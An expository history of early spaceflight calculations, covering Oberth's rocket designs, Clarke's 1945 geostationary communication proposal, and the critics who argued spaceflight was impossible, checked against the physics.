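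An engine, however, works better at high pressure. Oberth solved this by keeping the pressure in the tanks low and putting pumps between them and the combustion chamber, so that only the chamber and the pipes leading to it had to be strong. The pumps, which he designed himself, forced a fine spray of fuel into the chamber, where it met oxygen gas already heated to 700 °C.

Lead was a bad choice for the hydrogen tank because it is denser than copper and, at room temperature, less than a tenth as strong. Cold makes lead stronger, but it is still a poor material for a light tank. As with Tsiolkovsky's iron pipe, someone could correct the mistake and keep the design, because thin walls and internal pressure work with other metals too.

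Cooling was harder to work out on paper. Oberth planned to cool the chamber and nozzles, but the heat reaching their walls depends on how the flame mixes and flows. In 1923, only a test could show whether a given wall would survive.

### Model E

Model E is designed to weigh 300 tonnes at launch and carry a single observer. It floats upright in the sea, and its alcohol stage brings it to between 3 and 4 km/s. It then drops the empty stage and the metal cap that shielded its nose from the air. The hydrogen stage carries the cabin, with a parachute above it, and steers with small nozzles because fins don't work in a vacuum. It can keep climbing or turn sideways into orbit. In Model E, a shared combustion chamber feeds a honeycomb of nozzles, while Model B's engine has only one nozzle.

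Suppose the alcohol stage has to deliver 3 km/s plus 1.5 km/s for gravity and air resistance, and that its tanks and engines weigh a tenth as much as its propellant. Whether 300 tonnes can carry a person to orbit this way then depends on the exhaust velocity.

| Exhaust velocity of the alcohol stage | Mass left when its propellant is gone | Its empty tanks and engines | Left for the hydrogen stage |
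|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 km/s (Oberth's higher figure) | 21 tonnes | 28 tonnes | nothing |
| 2.2 km/s (within Clarke's range for 1945) | 39 tonnes | 26 tonnes | 13 tonnes |

The ship works if the alcohol stage has an exhaust velocity of 2.2 km/s. A 13-tonne hydrogen stage with an exhaust velocity of 4 km/s can then go from 3 km/s to orbital velocity and arrive with nearly 3 tonnes for the cabin, the observer and the parachute. At Oberth's lower figure for alcohol, the ship works only if the tanks and engines weigh well under 8% as much as the propellant. His thin tanks might have allowed that, but nobody had built one. His design made the possibility of human spaceflight depend on two numbers that engineers could measure, the exhaust velocity and the weight of the tanks and engines relative to the propellant.

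Leaving the Earth for good takes more speed, and Noordung put the ideal speed at 12.5 km/s. Gatland (1944), in the British magazine series *Rocket Propulsion*, described another of Oberth's spaceships, which had three stages that all burned hydrogen and oxygen. At an exhaust velocity of 4 km/s, three stages with a mass ratio of only 3 each give a total ideal speed of 13.2 km/s.

Oberth had less evidence that passengers would be safe. After its booster drops off, Model B accelerates at about ten times the rate of gravity, so everything on board presses down with about eleven times its normal weight. Instruments can withstand that, but a crewed ship has to accelerate more gently and so loses more speed to gravity.

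The descent was a bigger gap in the design. Model B's last stage would fall back into the air at about 5 km/s. At that speed each kilogram carries about 13 million joules, enough to melt a kilogram of aluminium more than ten times, and a ship returning from orbit carries more than twice as much per kilogram. Nearly all of that energy has to go into heating the air instead of the ship before any parachute can open, so a parachute in the nose deals only with the last and easiest part of the descent.

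### Stations and costs

Oberth wanted a station in orbit as well as a ship to reach it. Winter (1983), a history of the early rocket societies, credits him with treating human spaceflight as an engineering problem, down to space food, space suits and the running of a station. He also proposed surveying land from orbit, putting telescopes in space and using large mirrors to reflect sunlight onto the ground.

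A telescope or a surveyor needs only a modest station, but the mirrors would have to be much larger. Because the Sun appears as a disc rather than a point, a flat mirror 1,000 km up spreads its light over a patch at least 9 km wide, however small the mirror is. To make that patch as bright as day, the mirror has to be about 9 km across. Such a mirror is physically possible, but it would require vastly more cargo than a ship with room for one observer could deliver.

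According to Noordung, Oberth estimated that Model B would cost 10,000 to 20,000 marks, including the preliminary experiments, and that a ship with one observer would cost over a million. He thought such a ship might make about 100 flights, which would spread a million marks out to 10,000 a flight. He estimated that a larger ship could carry a pilot and 2 tonnes of cargo to orbit for 50,000 to 60,000 marks a trip. The cost per trip depends heavily on reusing the ship, and Oberth had no tests of a tank, an engine or a landing from which to judge how long a ship would last.

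### The rejected thesis

Heidelberg is more likely than Göttingen to have rejected Oberth's doctoral thesis, since he finished his studies at Heidelberg before returning to Romania. Linda Hall Library's *Hermann Oberth* (2026) and Eisenbibliothek both name Göttingen, but no account on either side cites a university record, so some doubt remains. The examiners thought the thesis utopian, and none of these accounts mentions them finding an error in the calculations. The University of Cluj, in Romania, accepted it in 1923.

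In an addendum to the published book, Oberth compared his results with Goddard's. The two men had reached their results independently, according to OPS Journal's *Oberth's Appreciation of Goddard's Rocket Inventions*.

Oberth's *Wege zur Raumschiffahrt* ("Ways to Spaceflight", 1929) expanded his earlier book from 92 pages to more than 400. About 209 of these covered physics and technology, about 160 covered possible uses, and only 33 covered construction. The book won the first REP-Hirsch prize, which Robert Esnault-Pelterie and the banker André-Louis Hirsch had founded to encourage work on spaceflight. Oberth dedicated it to the film director Fritz Lang and the writer Thea von Harbou, and his income from their film *Frau im Mond* ("Woman in the Moon") helped him finish it.

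### The film rocket

The film company, Ufa, hired Oberth as an adviser and wanted him to build and launch a real rocket as publicity. He advertised for helpers in a newspaper. One was Rudolf Nebel, who had an engineering diploma but had been selling kitchen gadgets, and another was Alexander Scherschevsky, a Russian student of aviation. Ufa wanted a rocket at least 13.7 metres long, but Nebel suggested a small one that would hold 1.9 litres of propellant. They settled on one 2.1 metres long that held 7.6 litres, and gave themselves three months.

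They ran late, and Oberth said an explosion in the autumn of 1929 left his nerves "almost shattered". As the premiere approached, he switched to a cruder rocket in which sticks of carbon would burn from the top down in liquid oxygen. Its engine sat in the nose, which Winter calls poorly conceived for stability. Oberth never found a carbon-rich material that burned properly. The film opened in Berlin on 15 October 1929, and the rocket never flew. He later called the episode disgraceful and pointed out that he was not a trained mechanic.

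Oberth and Nebel kept using the equipment Ufa had bought, now for the German Rocket Society, a club of spaceflight enthusiasts. With three younger members, including 18-year-old Wernher von Braun, they rebuilt Oberth's *Kegeldüse* ("cone nozzle"), a steel and copper engine. Franz Ritter, director of the Reich Institute for Chemistry and Technology, had offered to test it and certify the result. On 23 July 1930 the engine ran for 90 seconds on 6 kg of liquid oxygen and 1 kg of petrol, with a steady thrust of about 7 kg.

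The engine produced a thrust of 7 kg, or about 69 newtons, and burned 7 kg of petrol and oxygen in 90 seconds, or 0.078 kg a second. Dividing the thrust by the burning rate gives an exhaust velocity of about 880 m/s. That is little more than half of what Oberth had expected from alcohol, a weaker fuel, and means the engine turned only about 6% of the petrol's heat into motion of the exhaust. This may be partly because it used 6 kg of oxygen for each kilogram of petrol, when about 3.5 kg is enough to burn it completely. The surplus oxygen cooled the flame, which slowed the exhaust but probably helped the metal survive.

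At an exhaust velocity of 880 m/s, a single rocket would need a mass ratio of nearly 8,000 to reach orbital velocity, and the engine's 7 kg of thrust could not have lifted even Model B's booster. But the engine had burned liquid fuel steadily for a minute and a half without destroying itself, which no calculation could have guaranteed. Soon afterwards Oberth went back to teaching in the Romanian town of Mediaș, and nobody ever built Model B or Model E.

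## How did Clarke work out satellite communications in 1945?

Clarke expected rockets to reach orbit within years, and he proposed using satellites to relay television. He calculated where the satellites should go, how many the world would need, how much power they would use and what mass ratio a rocket would need to reach orbit.

### Television and the horizon

Long-distance radio in 1945 relied on the ionosphere, the electrically charged upper layers of the atmosphere, which reflect radio waves of moderate frequency back to the ground. Telephone calls and telegrams could therefore cross an ocean, though not reliably. Television uses much higher frequencies, which the ionosphere does not reflect, so its signals reach little farther than the horizon.

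From a height h, the horizon is about √(2Rh) away, where R is the radius of the Earth, so a transmitter 300 metres up has a horizon 62 km away. Clarke put the service area of even a well-placed station at about a hundred miles across. To cover Britain, engineers would have to link many transmitters through repeaters no more than fifty miles apart. On a continent they could afford to reach only the main cities, and in mid-ocean they would have nowhere to put a repeater.

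A transmitter has to go four times as high to reach twice as far. The same pages of the magazine described an American plan to extend the radius of coverage from 50 to 211 miles by broadcasting from an aircraft at 30,000 feet. The formula gives 212 miles for that height. A transmitter has to be thousands of kilometres up to span an ocean, which is higher than any aircraft can fly.

### The 24-hour orbit

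An antenna on the ground has to turn to follow a satellite in a low orbit, and the satellite soon drops below the horizon. Clarke chose the geostationary orbit so that people could point their antennas at a satellite once and leave them there.

The radius of this orbit follows from the formula for orbital speed, v = √(GM/r), and the length of a day. The satellite travels a distance of 2πr in each circuit, so the time it takes is

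T = 2πr/v = 2π√(r³/GM)

Solving for the radius gives

r = (GMT²/4π²)^(1/3)

With T = 86,400 seconds, r is 42,240 km, which Clarke rounded to 42,000. The satellite's height above the ground is about 36,000 km.

Lakdiva's *The 1945 Proposal by Arthur C. Clarke for Geostationary Satellite Communications* gives the exact radius as 42,164 km. The Earth takes only 23 hours and 56 minutes to turn once relative to the stars. The Sun takes four minutes more to return to the same place in the sky, because the Earth has meanwhile moved along its orbit. A satellite with a period of exactly 24 hours would therefore drift west by about one degree a day. Clarke's round figure was too coarse to show the difference, which a satellite operator can correct with a small change of speed.

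### Why three stations

From a distance r from the Earth's centre, a satellite's view ends where its line of sight just touches the surface. The angle θ between the point directly below the satellite and the edge of its view, measured at the Earth's centre, is given by

cos θ = R/r

For the 24-hour orbit, θ is 81.3 degrees, so one satellite covers 162.6 degrees of longitude along the equator. Two satellites together cover 325 degrees, which leaves gaps, and three cover the whole equator with plenty of overlap.

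Clarke placed his three stations 120 degrees apart, at 30° east for Africa and Europe, 150° east for China and Oceania, and 90° west for the Americas. At this spacing, each station has a direct line of sight to the other two. The straight line between any two passes 21,000 km from the Earth's centre, well clear of the planet, so a programme could go up to one station, across to another and down on the other side of the world.

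Clarke slightly overstated the coverage. Each station covers 42% of the Earth's surface, not half, and none reaches the poles. Midway between two stations, coverage stops at about 72 degrees of latitude, but nearly everyone on Earth lives within range. He also didn't mention the delay. A radio signal takes about a quarter of a second to travel up to the station and back down. Television viewers would not notice this, but a person on the telephone waits an extra half-second for each reply.

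### How much power?

Clarke began with the simplest antenna, a dipole, which is a straight rod half a wavelength long. A dipole that radiates P watts produces, at a distance of d metres, a field of

e = 6.85√P / d volts per metre

Solving for the power gives P = (ed/6.85)². With d = 42,000 km, this is 3.76 × 10¹³ e² watts if e is in volts per metre, or

P = 37.6 e² watts

if e is in microvolts (millionths of a volt) per metre. Some online copies of Clarke's article print "V" where the formula needs "µV", and anyone who uses them gets an answer a million million times too small.

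Clarke assumed a field strength of 50 microvolts per metre at the ground, the American standard for FM radio. The square of 50 is 2,500, so the dipole has to radiate 94,000 watts.

A dipole wastes nearly all of this power because it radiates in almost every direction. Seen from the station, the Earth is a disc about 17 degrees wide, which fills only 1/174 of the sphere around it. An ideal beam that covered only the disc would be 106 times as strong as the dipole's. Clarke assumed a gain of 80, which is reasonable for a real antenna and reduces the power needed to about 1.2 kW. He thought a field strength of 10 microvolts per metre might be enough, which would take 1/25 of that power, or about 50 watts.

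The antenna would be small. At 3,000 megacycles (now called megahertz), the wavelength is 10 cm. A beam's width in radians is roughly the wavelength divided by the width of the mirror, so a mirror one metre across gives a beam about 6 degrees wide. Nearly all the beam's power would land on the Earth, as Clarke wrote, though places near the edge of the disc would get much less than places in the middle.

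The London television service used an average of about 3 kW to reach an area less than fifty miles in radius. Clarke's station would cover more than 10,000 times that area with less than half the power.

These figures work for sound but not for pictures. Every receiver has random electrical noise, which grows with the range of frequencies it takes in. A television channel about 5 megahertz wide has about 25 times the noise of an FM radio channel. Clarke imagined receiving mirrors about a foot across. In a field of 50 microvolts per metre, such a mirror collects at most 24 times as much power as the noise of an ideal television receiver, and at 10 microvolts per metre it collects about as much power as the noise. A clear picture needs roughly a thousand times as much signal power as noise. Even with ideal receivers, viewers would need mirrors about 2 metres wide, or the station would need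 a transmitter of about 50 kW, and the receivers of 1945 were much noisier than that.

### Sunlight and eclipses

Clarke's proposal could still work despite an error of this size because the station had so much sunlight available. In space, each square metre facing the Sun receives 1.35 kW, so a mirror 50 metres in radius, with an area of 7,850 square metres, collects about 10,600 kW. Clarke expected to turn at least a quarter of this, or about 2,600 kW, into useful power, by steam engine or perhaps by photoelectric cells. That is about fifty times what the stronger television transmitter would radiate. At the same efficiency, a mirror of only 4 square metres would be enough for his 1.2 kW.

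The station loses solar power when it passes through the Earth's shadow. This happens once a day around the equinoxes, in March and September, when the Sun is almost directly over the equator. For most of the year the station stays in sunlight, because the Earth's axis is tilted and the shadow falls above or below the orbit.

On the longest crossing, the shadow covers 17.4 degrees of the orbit, because it is about as wide as the Earth. The station moves through 360 degrees in 24 hours, or one degree every four minutes, so it is dark for about 69½ minutes. Because the Sun is a disc and not a point, the darkness is complete for about 67 minutes, with a couple of minutes of partial shadow on either side. Clarke gave 1 hour 9 minutes and concluded that storing enough energy to get through the darkness would be no problem.

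Clarke was less careful with the other eclipse figures. He dated the spring eclipses from the end of February to 11 April, about three weeks either side of the equinox, which is nearly right. The autumn eclipse season should last just as long, but he started it on 12 September, some ten days late. He also estimated the total time in darkness at about two days a year, but it is a little over three. Neither error affects the design, since the batteries only have to last through the longest eclipse.

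### The rocket appendix

In an appendix, Clarke worked out what rocket would be needed to launch the satellites. He put the required velocity at 10 km/s before gravity losses. With an exhaust velocity of 3.3 km/s, which he expected from new designs and fuels, the rocket equation gives a mass ratio of about 20.

He then corrected for gravity in the same way as Tsiolkovsky, but wrote a for the acceleration that remains after gravity has taken its share. The speed the engine has to supply then grows by the factor (a + g)/a. Speed is in the exponent of the mass ratio, so the correction goes there too:

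R_g = R^((a + g)/a)

Some online copies lose the exponent and print R multiplied by (a + g)/a, but Clarke's own numbers fit only the version with the exponent. He took an acceleration of 5g, which makes the exponent 1.2, and got a ratio of 37. Raising 20 to the power 1.2 gives 36, or 38 with the unrounded ratio of 20.7, while multiplying 20 by 1.2 gives only 24.

The correction raises his velocity budget from 10 to 12 km/s. But that budget is for the lowest orbit, and he wanted his relay 36,000 km up. To get there from a low orbit above the equator, a rocket first has to speed up by 2.4 km/s to enter a long elliptical orbit. At the top of the ellipse it moves at only 1.6 km/s, and it needs another 1.5 km/s to stay at that height. The appendix leaves out these two firings, which add 3.9 km/s to the budget.

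Clarke's generous allowance for losses partly made up for the omission, because he calculated the gravity loss for a vertical climb, the worst case. A real launch to low orbit takes about 9.4 km/s, so the whole trip to geostationary orbit takes about 13.3 km/s. At his exhaust velocity, that requires a mass ratio of 56 instead of 37. With a modern hydrogen engine, the ratio drops to 21.

Clarke knew that no single rocket could reach a mass ratio of 37 and relied on step-rockets, in which the mass ratios of the stages multiply. The V-2 had a mass ratio of 3.3, so three stages like it would give 36 and four would give nearly 120. His plan needed better engines than the V-2's but not better tanks.

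Clarke didn't calculate the launch weight. Like Tsiolkovsky in 1903, he had shown that a rocket could go fast enough but had not added up the weight of its metal. The V-2 weighed about 14 times as much as its payload. A stack of four stages in the same proportions would weigh 14 × 14 × 14 × 14, or about 38,000, times as much as the relay on top. If the tanks and engines of each stage weighed only a tenth as much as its propellant, three stages would be enough, and a one-tonne relay would need a rocket of about 150 tonnes. Clarke also wrote that his system would cost only a fraction as much as the ground networks it replaced, but he gave no price for either.

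### Does radio get through the ionosphere?

All of this would be useless if signals could not pass between the ground and the station. Clarke admitted that there was "as yet no direct evidence" of radio waves doing so. Engineers knew that the ionosphere did not reflect shorter radio waves back to Earth, but it might have been absorbing them.

Theory suggested, however, that high-frequency radio waves would get through the ionosphere. A radio wave makes the free electrons there oscillate, and at low frequencies the moving electrons send the wave back down. At high frequencies the field reverses so quickly that the electrons hardly move, and the wave continues almost undisturbed. Clarke added some indirect evidence. Light, a wave of the same kind at a much higher frequency, gets through. Medium-high-frequency radio waves pass through one layer of the ionosphere, reflect off a higher one and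 pass back through the first. Meteors in or above the higher layer had also returned radio echoes. He thought it fairly certain that everything from 50 to 100,000 megacycles would pass without too much absorption. He was right about the ionosphere, but oxygen in the air below it absorbs almost everything near 60,000 megacycles.

He did not mention other evidence from 1933, when the American engineer Karl Jansky reported radio noise from beyond the Earth, which showed that some waves were getting in. The Hungarian physicist Zoltán Bay explained in *Reflection of Microwaves from the Moon* that this did not settle the question, because nobody knew how strong the noise was before it reached the ionosphere or, therefore, how much of it the ionosphere had removed.

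Clarke proposed two tests, measuring radio signals from a V-2 above the atmosphere and looking for radio echoes from the Moon. John DeWitt, an American radio engineer, had already tried to detect Moon echoes in May 1940 with an 80-watt transmitter, but his receiver was not sensitive enough. A German radar team picked up echoes by accident in 1943 or 1944, according to Project Diana's *The Moonbounce Zeitgeist*. When the antenna pointed east, a technician noticed a disturbance two seconds after the transmitted signal, and the team realised that the antenna was aimed at the Moon behind the clouds. They handed the equipment over to the army and did not pursue the discovery.

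DeWitt succeeded in bouncing radio waves off the Moon on 10 January 1946, three months after Clarke's article came out. By then he was running a US Army laboratory in New Jersey, and his team used modified army radar equipment. *To See the Unseen*, a NASA history of radar astronomy, describes the experiment. The antenna could turn but not tilt, so the team had to wait for the Moon to rise through its beam. The echoes came back after about 2.5 seconds, the time radio waves take to reach the Moon and return. The army kept the result quiet for two weeks while outside experts checked it. When the team demonstrated the experiment to them, nothing happened until a truck drove past, which DeWitt believed had shaken a faulty part into working again.

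Bay's team got its own echoes on 6 February, with much weaker signals. Bay calculated that an echo would be far fainter than the receiver's noise. His transmitter sent a pulse every three seconds, and after each one a rotating switch connected the receiver to ten small cells in turn, so that each cell always recorded the same moment after the pulse. The current released hydrogen in the cells, and the gas accumulated over as many as a thousand pulses. An echo adds to the same cell every time, while noise is as likely to subtract as to add. After n pulses the echo has grown n times and the noise only √n times, so a thousand pulses make the echo stand out about 32 times better.

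Each echo had crossed the ionosphere twice, and in New Jersey it crossed at a low angle, where the path through is longest. Bay found that absorption was of the order that theory had predicted. He used a wavelength of 2.5 metres, or 120 megacycles, while Clarke's example was 3,000 megacycles. The ionosphere affects waves less as their frequency rises, so 120 megacycles was, if anything, the harder test. These results confirmed Clarke's premise eleven years before the first satellite.

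### What was new in 1945

Clarke put the idea on paper three times that year. In February, Wireless World printed his letter about the V-2. He ended it by suggesting that three repeaters, 120 degrees apart, could bring television to the whole planet, and apologised that this would be no use to post-war planners. The letter contains no calculation of power or coverage.

In May 1945 Clarke typed six copies of a memorandum, *The Space-Station: Its Radio Applications*, and passed them round privately. Tweney quotes its main argument in *May 25, 1945*. Writers on spaceflight had thought of a space station as a refuelling depot. Clarke expected that use to be temporary, but argued that for worldwide television a station "has no practical alternative".

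He wrote the full article in late June, under the title *The Future of World Communications*, and submitted it to the Royal Air Force censor on 7 July. He sent it to the magazine on 13 August. The editor accepted it on 1 September and changed the title. According to Lakdiva, Clarke forgot about the February letter until engineers at the Sri Lanka Broadcasting Corporation reminded him in 1968.

Clarke's article begins with the shortcomings of television, but his own starting point was spaceflight. He belonged to the British Interplanetary Society, a club of spaceflight enthusiasts, and recalled decades later that its members had been "trying to persuade people to pay for exploration of the moon and planets". *The prophet business* (Skogerboe and Baneke, 2025) quotes him as saying that he was looking for a commercial use for space technology when he thought of television. He wanted the answer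 to favour rockets, so his arithmetic is worth checking, and it is mostly correct.

Herman Potočnik, writing as Noordung, had already described the geostationary orbit in a 1929 book, which Clarke cited. Potočnik gave the orbit's radius as 42,300 km and its speed as 3,080 m/s, and compared a station there to the top of an imaginary tower 35,900 km high. His station had a solar power plant and a large radio set for telegraph and telephone contact with the ground. He expected short, directed radio waves to get through the ionosphere if they had enough power. But he wanted the station mainly for observing the Earth and the stars, and its radio was for the crew's own messages.

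Tsiolkovsky and Oberth had also come close to the idea. T. N. Zhelnina points out in a foreword to the 2010 edition of Potočnik's book that Tsiolkovsky had described an orbit with a period of one day in a story published in 1920. He liked the orbit because it had almost constant sunlight. In 1923 Oberth had listed telegraph links between places on Earth among the uses of a space station, but when he read Potočnik's book he rejected the 24-hour orbit for such a station.

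Clarke combined Oberth's idea of using space stations for communication with Potočnik's geostationary orbit. Potočnik's plan did not include Clarke's three linked stations, the broadcast to everyone below or the estimate of the transmitter's power. The power estimate was the strongest support for Clarke's claim that the system was feasible, because the other parts would have been useless if the signal had needed a million kilowatts.

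## Why did other calculations show that spaceflight was impossible?

Between 1920 and 1956, a newspaper writer, two professors, two government scientists and an Astronomer Royal dismissed spaceflight or the long-range rocket. The newspaper writer and one of the professors made mistakes in physics. The other professor did his mathematics correctly, but for a wasteful flight. The other three were mostly talking about cost, usefulness or dates, although people later retold some of their remarks as claims that spaceflight was impossible.

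### Nothing to push against

On 13 January 1920, an anonymous New York Times piece, *A Severe Strain on Credulity*, commented on Robert Goddard's idea of sending a rocket to the Moon with a charge that would flash visibly on impact. The writer accepted that the rocket could carry instruments to the top of the atmosphere, but thought that further explosions would not speed it up beyond the air, because it would have only a vacuum to react against. This is wrong because a rocket is pushed by the gas it expels. Goddard had demonstrated thrust in a vacuum in 1915, according to Astronomy's *Jan. 13, 1920* (2026).

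Retellings often omit the end of the editorial, where the writer concedes that a rocket moving fast enough when it leaves the atmosphere "may reach the moon". Under the writer's mistaken physics, though, the rocket would have to reach escape velocity within the lowest 100 km, which would take an average acceleration of about 64 times gravity.

Some copies also change the tone. In the original, the writer says it would be absurd to claim that Goddard does not understand action and reaction, then adds that he "only seems to lack the knowledge ladled out daily in high schools". Spy Hill's *A Severe Strain on the Credulity* omits the words about absurdity, which turns the sarcasm into a direct accusation of ignorance. Goddard answered popular fallacies about his proposal in *That Moon Rocket Proposition* (Scientific American, 1921). The newspaper printed its correction on 17 July 1969, the day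 after Apollo 11 launched. As Motherboard recounts, it accepted that a rocket works in a vacuum and regretted the error.

### Must the fuel escape too?

Alexander Bickerton, whom Darling, in *Bickerton, Alexander William (1842–1929)*, describes as a somewhat eccentric New Zealand astronomer, attacked the "foolish idea of shooting at the moon" in 1926. The passage is famous because Clarke quoted it in *Profiles of the Future* (1962), a book about the limits of technology, with cuts that he marked. Bickerton reasoned in four steps:

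1. A projectile must travel at 7 miles a second to escape the Earth.
2. At that speed, each gram of it has an energy of 15,180 calories.
3. Nitroglycerine releases less than 1,500 calories per gram.
4. Nitroglycerine therefore has only a tenth of the energy it needs to escape, even with nothing to carry.

The first three steps are correct. Seven miles a second is 11.3 km/s, and ½v² gives about 63 million joules per kilogram, or roughly 15,200 calories per gram. The fourth step would matter only if the explosive itself had to escape, but a rocket burns its propellant on the way and leaves nearly all of it behind.

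The rocket equation shows how much nitroglycerine the flight would take. Its 1,500 calories per gram are 6.28 million joules per kilogram. If all of that energy became motion of the exhaust, the exhaust velocity would be

√(2 × 6.28 × 10⁶) ≈ 3,540 m/s

To reach an escape velocity of 11.2 km/s, the rocket then needs a mass ratio of

e^(11.2/3.54) ≈ 24

Burning 23 kg of nitroglycerine can give 1 kg enough speed to escape the Earth, ignoring losses to gravity and air resistance. The first 12 kg bring the rocket to only about 2.5 km/s. The last kilogram adds just as much speed, because by then the rocket's mass is only 2 kg, including that kilogram of fuel.

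In his reply to Bickerton, Clarke wrote that a rocket would need at least ten pounds of nitroglycerine for each pound of payload, and more because of the weight of its tanks and motor. Ten pounds is the least that could supply the energy, but even a rocket with weightless tanks needs 23 pounds. For a payload of 1 kg, the 23 kg of nitroglycerine release 144 million joules, and the exhaust carries away more than half of that energy.

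Clarke also objected that Bickerton had chosen a poor fuel, since kerosene and oxygen hold more energy than nitroglycerine. But Bickerton's test would have ruled out even hydrogen and oxygen, which release 3,825 calories per gram, only a quarter of what he required. Even with the exhaust speed of 2.4 km/s that Goddard had measured with smokeless powder, a rocket could in principle escape, though it would have to weigh about 106 times as much at launch as after burning its fuel.

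An editor's note in a 2017 online reprint of Clarke's chapter suggests that Bickerton was writing about a cannon. His energy argument would fail for a cannon too, because the explosive does not have to go to the Moon with the shell.

### A million tons for one pound

J. W. Campbell, an astronomer at the University of Alberta, published "Rocket Flight to the Moon" in the Philosophical Magazine in January 1941. He was responding to a newspaper's suggestion that a flight to the Moon now seemed less remote than television had a century earlier. Campbell calculated that a rocket would have to weigh a million tons at launch to carry one pound of payload to the Moon and back. Clarke estimated that the correct figure, with 1962 technology, was very roughly one ton.

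Clarke found nothing wrong with Campbell's mathematics. He blamed the result on a path that wasted energy and an acceleration so low that the rocket burned most of its fuel holding itself up near the Earth. Clarke did not give Campbell's exhaust velocity, but a simple example shows how a few poor choices can lead to a figure of this size.

Suppose one ship leaves the Earth, lands on the Moon, takes off again and uses its engine to brake to a standstill on its return. Without losses, it needs 11.2 km/s to leave, 2.4 to land, 2.4 to take off and 11.2 to stop, or 27.2 km/s in all. If its engine gives an acceleration only 1.3 times that of gravity, it has to climb for about 25 minutes to reach escape speed. The departure and the return then each take 19 km/s instead of 11.2, allowing for gravity weakening with height. The launch masses below leave out the tanks and engines.

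| Assumptions | Velocity budget | Launch mass per pound brought home |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaust of 2 km/s, weak engine, braking by engine at the Earth | 42.8 km/s | about 900,000 tons |
| The same, but an engine strong enough to make gravity losses negligible | 27.2 km/s | 360 tons |
| The same strong engine, but the atmosphere does the braking | 16.0 km/s | 1.3 tons |
| The same again, with an exhaust of 3 km/s | 16.0 km/s | 0.09 tons |

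The masses differ so widely because the launch mass grows exponentially with the velocity budget. Landing the whole ship on the Moon also adds to the launch mass, because the ship has to carry the propellant for the journey home down to the surface and back up. Leaving that propellant in orbit around the Moon could cut the launch mass by up to a factor of five.

The use of a single stage cannot explain Campbell's figure of a million tons for one pound, which is a mass ratio of about two billion. If a single-stage rocket's tanks and engines weigh a tenth as much as its propellant, its mass ratio can never exceed 11, however big it is, so no amount of propellant would have been enough. Campbell must have treated the tanks as practically weightless or assumed that the rocket would shed them as it flew.

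Newspapers had already reported a much lighter design in 1938, when they covered a talk by A. D. Ross, a professor at the University of Western Australia, about a British plan for a Moon ship. Papers Past's *Rocket Ship Plans* gives its weight as 5,000 tons, including a 20-ton cabin and three charges of hydrogen and oxygen weighing 4,000, 400 and 60 tons. That leaves 520 tons for everything else. If this is divided among the three stages in proportion to their propellant, and the exhaust velocity is 4 km/s, the stages provide a total velocity change of 16.7 km/s. Before losses, that is just enough for a round trip with braking in the atmosphere. The ship weighs 250 pounds for each pound of cabin, about nine million times less than Campbell's figure. The design had no tested engine or heat shield, but Campbell's calculation did not rule it out.

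### Missiles, money and usefulness

Lord Cherwell, Winston Churchill's scientific adviser, correctly told the House of Lords in May 1945 that a very long-range rocket would have to be more than 90% fuel. To fly 3,000 miles, a missile has to reach about 5.8 km/s, or about 7 km/s allowing for losses. At an exhaust velocity of 2.5 km/s, about 94% of its launch weight must be propellant. Cherwell let his listeners conclude that such a missile would be useless. Clarke granted that this was true enough until the atomic bomb appeared that summer. A 200-ton rocket could carry a 5-ton atomic bomb, and although that payload is only 2.5% of the rocket's weight, the missile would be useful because the bomb could destroy a city.

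Vannevar Bush, who had directed American scientific research during the war, gave evidence to a Senate committee that December. In the passage Clarke quotes, Bush calls a 3,000-mile rocket "impossible for many years" and specifies that he means one carrying an atomic bomb and accurate enough to hit a particular city. Bush was forecasting when a particular weapon would exist, and he was right that accuracy would be hard to achieve. At this range, an error of 1 m/s in the missile's speed when the engine stops moves the point of impact by about 2.4 km. General Leslie Groves, who had run the atomic bomb project, told the Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy (1945) that practically everything within about a mile and a quarter (2 km) of the explosion at Hiroshima had been burned and blasted. To land within that distance of its target, a missile's speed would have to be correct to within about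 0.8 m/s, or one part in 7,000, even with no error in direction.

Gainor (2011), in *The United States Air Force and the Emergence of the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile*, argues that the United States gave long-range missiles low priority before 1954 mainly because early atomic bombs had limited power and the missiles were technically difficult. Hydrogen bombs changed the calculation because they were smaller and typically hundreds of times as powerful. The reach of a blast grows roughly with the cube root of its power, so a bomb 300 times as powerful can miss by nearly seven times as much and still destroy its target. The American Atlas and the Soviet R-7 both first flew in 1957, twelve years after Bush spoke. His forecast of "many years" was defensible, but he also wanted the American public to leave such missiles out of its thinking, which was poor advice about a weapon that took years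 to develop. Theodore von Kármán was less dismissive. His 1945 report for the American air force, reprinted by Gorn and von Kármán, includes a figure of a 6,000-mile rocket.

Richard Woolley is famous for calling space travel "utter bilge" when he arrived in England in 1956 to become Astronomer Royal. Pharos (1956), a columnist in The Spectator, reported at the time that he had been speaking of "all this talk of interplanetary travel". A 2004 letter to Times Higher Education words this slightly differently, as "all this writing about space travel", and has Woolley adding that going to the Moon would cost as much as a major war. The letter also says that he knew about the plans to launch small satellites. In the version Watson quotes in *Reaching for the Stars*, Woolley doubts that anyone will put up the money and thinks that spending the same amount on astronomical equipment would teach us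 more about the universe.

Later accounts mostly leave out these objections. In May 1957, The Spectator's *Going Up* placed Woolley among people who "hotly deny the possibility" of spaceflight. Today in Science History's *Sir Harold Spencer Jones Quotes* attributes "Space travel is bunk" to Woolley's predecessor and dates it to two weeks before Sputnik.

Woolley was close to right about the cost, but wrong that nobody would pay it. The Apollo programme cost about $25 billion, and the Korean War had cost the United States about $30 billion. Enthusiasts had estimated $4 billion for a trip to the Moon, according to Time. Woolley's preference for telescopes is harder to judge, because the atmosphere blocks some kinds of light. He knew this, and had suggested in 1936 that rockets could observe ultraviolet light from above the air.

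He made that suggestion in a *Nature* review of a book on rockets. The review is much better evidence against him than the remark about bilge. In it he wrote that the scheme presented "difficulties of so fundamental a nature" that he had to dismiss it as essentially impracticable. The passage Clarke quotes contains no supporting calculation.

### One design or every design

To prove that spaceflight is impossible, a critic has to rule out every design, because a single workable one would show that it is possible. The critic can't check designs that nobody has thought of yet, so the proof needs a limit that applies to all designs.

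Bickerton was looking for a physical limit that would rule out spaceflight, and energy was a reasonable place to look. But he compared the energy in a kilogram of fuel with the energy a kilogram needs to escape, as if the fuel and the payload were the same object. The correct requirement is that all the propellant must release at least as much energy as the payload gains. For nitroglycerine, that means at least ten kilograms per kilogram of payload, which does not rule out spaceflight.

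A correct proof can also cover many designs without covering all of them. If the tanks and engines weigh a fraction k of the propellant, a single rocket with exhaust velocity c can never go faster than

c × ln(1 + 1/k)

If a single-stage rocket's exhaust velocity is 2.4 km/s and its empty tanks have a tenth of the mass of the propellant they hold, the rocket can reach at most about 5.8 km/s, which is too slow for orbit. This limit does not apply to multistage rockets, which drop their empty tanks.

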